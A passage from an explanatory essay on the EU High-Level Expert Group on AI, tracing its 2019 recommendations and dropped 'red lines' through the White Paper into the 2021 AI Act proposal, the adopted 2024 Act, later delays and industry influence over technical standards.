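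Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher, writes in the comment *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that most people now know the term "ethics-washing", and warns that criticism of AI can also hide people's own responsibility for the values it embodies. Scholars who apply the term to the expert group rely heavily on Metzinger. Freiman considers the accusation more serious because it came from members, but he relies on published accounts by Metzinger and Coeckelbergh for what happened inside the group. Green calls Metzinger's story a "particularly striking account of ethics-washing in action". He compares the removal of the red lines to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Green's only source for the story is Metzinger's article, and he simplifies it by attributing the removal to industry representatives "eager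 for a 'positive vision'", whereas Metzinger had not blamed industry alone.

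## From the group's recommendations to the AI Act, June 2019 to 2026

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 26 June, eleven weeks after the Guidelines. Most of the 33 recommendations concern money, skills, data and research. But the members also asked for some of the prohibitions dropped from the Guidelines.

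ALLAI, an organisation whose founders had worked on the group's recommendations, lists a ban on AI-enabled "mass scale scoring of individuals" first among the highlights in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The members also wanted governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance and unjustified biometric tracking, counter surveillance by companies, and monitor and restrict lethal autonomous weapons. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019), AI systems would have to disclose that they are not human when they deal with people.

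The members demanded an outright ban only on scoring. On state surveillance, they wrote that a pervasive system "would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", a warning a government could accept while still building such a system. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the passage.

### Why the prohibitions came back

Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group and co-founder of the Danish organisation DataEthics, recalls in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations* (2019) that she raised all the critical concerns again in the last stretch of work, in meetings and in writing, and added a few more. She thought that these uses of AI needed research, policy and law as well as an ethics code. In recommendation 29.3 the members brought back the term "red lines", asking for a permanent dialogue with the people affected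 to define them, with prohibition as a possible result.

The new audience probably helped. Smuha explains that the Guidelines were for people who build and use AI, while the recommendations were for EU institutions and national governments. A ban in a voluntary code binds nobody, but lawmakers can enact one, so a member could consistently oppose a ban in the Guidelines and support it in the recommendations. A company also gave up less by signing a request to legislators than by endorsing a code that ruled out its own product. Metzinger's public attack in April may have made the missing red lines harder to refuse, but Hasselbalch does not mention it. She says the label never concerned her much as long as the areas stayed in the text.

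The term that Pachl accused Bonefeld-Dahl of removing from the Guidelines reappeared in Recommendation 29.3, which is in the chapter they shared, on governance and regulation. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) said that it "would disagree with some of the recommendations", without naming them, but fully supported the overall approach.

### The objection that uptake came first

Access Now applauded the scoring ban but complained that the document's "overriding aim" was to get as much AI as possible into companies and public services as soon as possible. Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's representative, said Europe needed safeguards, red lines and enforcement instead.

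The wording partly supports her. The members told policymakers to boost the use of AI across sectors, but asked them to "consider" a mandatory assessment for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. But the emphasis on uptake was partly the Commission's choice, because it had requested recommendations on investment as well as policy.

Vagueness was a more serious problem. A news report from The Verge, preserved as Access Now's *EU should ban AI powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance say experts*, counted the proposals on scoring and surveillance among the few concrete ones, but even their scope was unclear. Insurers, lenders and social media platforms all score people. A ban that covered them would restrict companies of the kind that sat on the group, while one limited to governments would barely affect those companies.

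The legal scholar Michael Veale made a different criticism in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), arguing that the members had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy. Large technology companies would have had good reason to avoid that subject. But the group did not avoid it entirely, since ALLAI's list includes a proposal that competition authorities consider a company's data when they assess its market power.

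### The White Paper and the end of the group

The Commission published its White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law, on 19 February 2020. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, who complained that the White Paper had ignored the group, also criticised its content in Tagesspiegel Background. They liked the plan to check AI systems before they reach the market, but warned that limiting these checks to high-risk sectors, as the Commission wanted, could become a "Trojan horse" for everything else. They also noted that the White Paper did not cover autonomous weapons and asked, without offering evidence, whether the arms industry had intervened.

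In 2020 the two philosophers also complained that the Commission had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. But in his 2021 interview, Metzinger gave such professorships as an example of what he had failed to get into the group's papers. He may have been thinking of the Guidelines, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about details that only he reports.

The group published its self-assessment checklist for developers on 17 July 2020, after a trial with over 350 organisations. Six days later, it ended its mandate with a paper on healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the group concluded that Europeans were "well protected from potential harm or discrimination", and that the main obstacles to AI in these sectors were a lack of skills, data and infrastructure.

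Nine months later the European Commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study it published to justify the AI Act. The Commission found that existing law did not protect people sufficiently, and wrote that voluntary principles "cannot build the necessary trust" because nobody can enforce them or check whether companies follow them. Consumer groups had said much the same about the Guidelines in 2019.

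### What the 2021 proposal took over

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its opening lines, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, are about AI's benefits to society and the "key competitive advantages" it can give companies. The rules themselves depend on how much risk a system poses:

- **Prohibited uses.** These were systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit vulnerable groups in ways likely to harm them, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.
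- **High-risk systems.** These were safety components in products that already need an outside inspection, such as medical devices, and a list of other uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Companies could sell them only if they met a set of requirements.
- **Systems that might deceive people.** Chatbots would have to identify themselves as machines, and users of deepfakes would have to label them.
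- **Everything else.** Spam filters and other minimal-risk systems would face no new duties, as eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* explains.

The Commission had dropped the White Paper's broad sectors. Officials reasoned that software for managing documents is low-risk even in a court, and that a dangerous use can occur in a harmless sector. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had made the second point a year earlier, though the officials may have reached it independently.

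The group's seven requirements correspond to the duties for high-risk systems as follows.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Duty for high-risk systems in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to supervise the system and stop it; no assessment of its effects on fundamental rights |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management |
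| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for training data; privacy left mainly to existing law |
| Transparency | Instructions that let users interpret the results |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | A check of the data for possible bias; accessibility left to voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No duty; environmental sustainability left to voluntary codes |
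| Accountability | Technical documentation, automatic logs and an assessment before sale |

On a strict count, five of the group's seven requirements became duties. Fairness is a borderline case, because the proposal required developers to look for bias in their data but did not require fair results. Wellbeing, which included a system's effects on democracy, was clearly left out. An inspector can test whether a recruitment program keeps logs but would struggle to measure such effects.

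Even the five gave companies considerable freedom. Most developers of the listed high-risk systems would check their own compliance and then enter their systems in a public database. By this time Smuha, the group's former coordinator, had become a critic of the Commission's approach. In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (2021), she and her co-authors argued that the proposal left developers too much discretion on politically charged questions. They also could not understand why the Commission had not classed emotion recognition as high-risk at the very least.

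### Where the bans came from

In its impact assessment, the Commission dates the preparatory work on the proposal to the group's creation in 2018 and cites the group's recommendations in support of the ban on social scoring. The influence of an advisory body is rarely documented this well. But the same passage also cites more than 60 NGOs and the European Parliament in support of the ban, and a footnote mentions scoring systems that public authorities had already set up in Denmark and the Netherlands, so the Commission might have banned social scoring without the group.

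The NGOs had asked for much more. In January 2021 the network European Digital Rights and 61 other organisations called for red lines on biometric mass surveillance, AI at borders, social scoring and predictive policing, according to EPIC's *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI* (2021). The Commission considered banning predictive policing and AI in border control but decided against it, because it thought the high-risk requirements would be enough and these systems could also do good. It cited the Council of Europe and UNICEF in support of the ban on manipulation. On biometric identification in public places, it could cite its own consultation on the White Paper, in which 55 per cent of the citizens who responded favoured a ban, compared with 30 per cent of civil society organisations.

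In the consultation, large businesses clearly supported the basic design of confining new duties to high-risk systems, as did 51 per cent of small and medium-sized firms. More civil society organisations opposed the idea than supported it. In June 2019 DigitalEurope had listed regulation "based on proportionality and risk" among the recommendations it liked best, along with "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision. The Commission put both into the proposal.

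So there is about as much textual evidence that the group passed along industry's preferences as that it passed along the critics' red lines, but not enough to prove either. Academics also supported the risk-based approach in the consultation, and officials modelled the proposal on EU product safety law, which already required stricter checks for riskier products.

### The red lines in the adopted Act

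Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated for three years and adopted the Act in 2024. The table shows what happened to the original red lines and the long-term risks from the December 2018 draft in the proposal and the final law.

| Proposed red line | Proposal of April 2021 | Act adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Banned for public authorities if it leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | Banned for companies as well, on similar conditions |
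| Automated identification | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions; other remote identification high-risk | The same approach, plus bans on untargeted scraping of facial images and on inferring emotions at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Covert AI | Chatbots must identify themselves unless it is obvious | The same duty |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the law, like all purely military AI | Still outside, with defence and national security |
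| Long-term risks | No provision | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks"; nothing on artificial consciousness |

The group changed its position on citizen scoring twice in about six months, from "never" to conditional acceptance and back to a ban. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal as a high-risk use under the AI Act.

The legislators added several bans that the Commission had not proposed. One prohibits using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, a narrower ban than the NGOs had asked for in 2021. The legislators also required public bodies, and some lenders and insurers, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Guidelines had included such an assessment, but the 2021 proposal had not. These additions came out of negotiations between Parliament and governments, years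 after the expert group had ended.

The rules on general-purpose models have even less to do with the group. In an interview in Samila's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (2024), the Act's lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, said that the proposal had contained no such rules and that Parliament and the governments added them after ChatGPT appeared. The legislators set the threshold for systemic risk by the computing power used in training, an idea Mazzini linked to an American executive order of 2023. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list losing control of a system whose behaviour departs from human intentions among the risks of these models. This resembles the warning about self-improving AI that Metzinger could not persuade most of the group to spell out in 2019, and ChatGPT seems to have changed lawmakers' minds about it.

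*Recital 27* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to the group's Guidelines and lists all seven requirements, including wellbeing, as "non-binding ethical principles". The Act's articles mention the EU's ethical guidelines again as material for voluntary codes of conduct.

### Delays, and who writes the standards

The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which include most of what the legislators took from the seven requirements, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. Companies repeatedly asked the EU to "stop the clock". In September 2025, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi also called for a pause, describing the Act as "a source of uncertainty" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025).

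Two months later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. This was close to what industry wanted, but the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed as a guide to compliance were late. In 2021 its officials had assumed that many of these standards would be ready within three or four years.

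The Act sets general goals, such as human oversight and robustness, and leaves the technical detail to what the impact assessment calls "market-driven standards". The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding requirement. Whoever writes the standard on human oversight therefore strongly influences how much oversight a company must provide.

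In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, examined the committee responsible for the AI standards. It found that 55 per cent of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. Business had a smaller share of the expert group by every published count. Engineers from industry have always written most product standards, which is sensible for matters such as the durability of a plug, but harder to defend when the committee has to decide what counts as adequate protection against a discriminatory recruitment program.

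Complaints about the EU's later work on AI have continued. One in 2025 was about the code of practice for general-purpose models, and another in June 2026 was about the Commission's AI envoy.
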